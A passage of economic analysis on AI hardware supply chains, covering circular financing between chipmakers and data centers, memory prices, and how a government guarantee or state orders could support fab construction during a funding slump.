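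"Circular" refers to deals in which a supplier helps pay for its own sales. Nvidia, for example, has put money into data centers that then buy its chips. SK hynix played down this worry in July, saying that companies leasing out data centers were starting to earn money from them. But when a chip designer finances its customers, the supply chain takes back some of the risk that those customers seemed to have taken on. Cahn also warned that the arrangement was fragile, because orders would drop sharply all along the chain if the big technology companies lost confidence.

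Buyers show little sign yet of having reached a spending limit. In October, SK hynix cited market research projecting that cloud companies would raise their capital spending by more than 60 percent in 2027, Nexithon Technologies reported. Suppliers are richer than ever, so a shortage of finance would appear first among chip buyers, especially AI labs and smaller cloud companies, and only later among chipmakers.

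Memory prices add to the strain on buyers. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimates that memory now accounts for about 35 percent of spending on AI infrastructure and compares its price to a tax. If that price fell by half and nothing else changed, the same budget would buy about 21 percent more. New memory plants would therefore loosen a physical limit and also let private companies keep expanding with less borrowing.

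A growing risk of a funding crisis strengthens the case for a guarantee up to a point. In the fab example, a supplier that sees a 30 percent chance of a slump builds even without a guarantee. At 40 percent it builds only with the guarantee, and at 55 percent the guarantee is too small to change its decision. A higher risk also makes the government more likely to have to pay. A guarantee made in 2026 might look wasteful at first because suppliers were building anyway, then look cheap a year later if the risk had risen.

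If private spending had already fallen, state orders would mostly fill idle production lines, and the net new share could be very high. A 25% drop in private spending would leave a gap about as large as an Apollo-sized program. Some hyperscalers would also be bound by take-or-pay contracts for memory they no longer wanted, and a state program could take over those deliveries without taking anything they planned to use.
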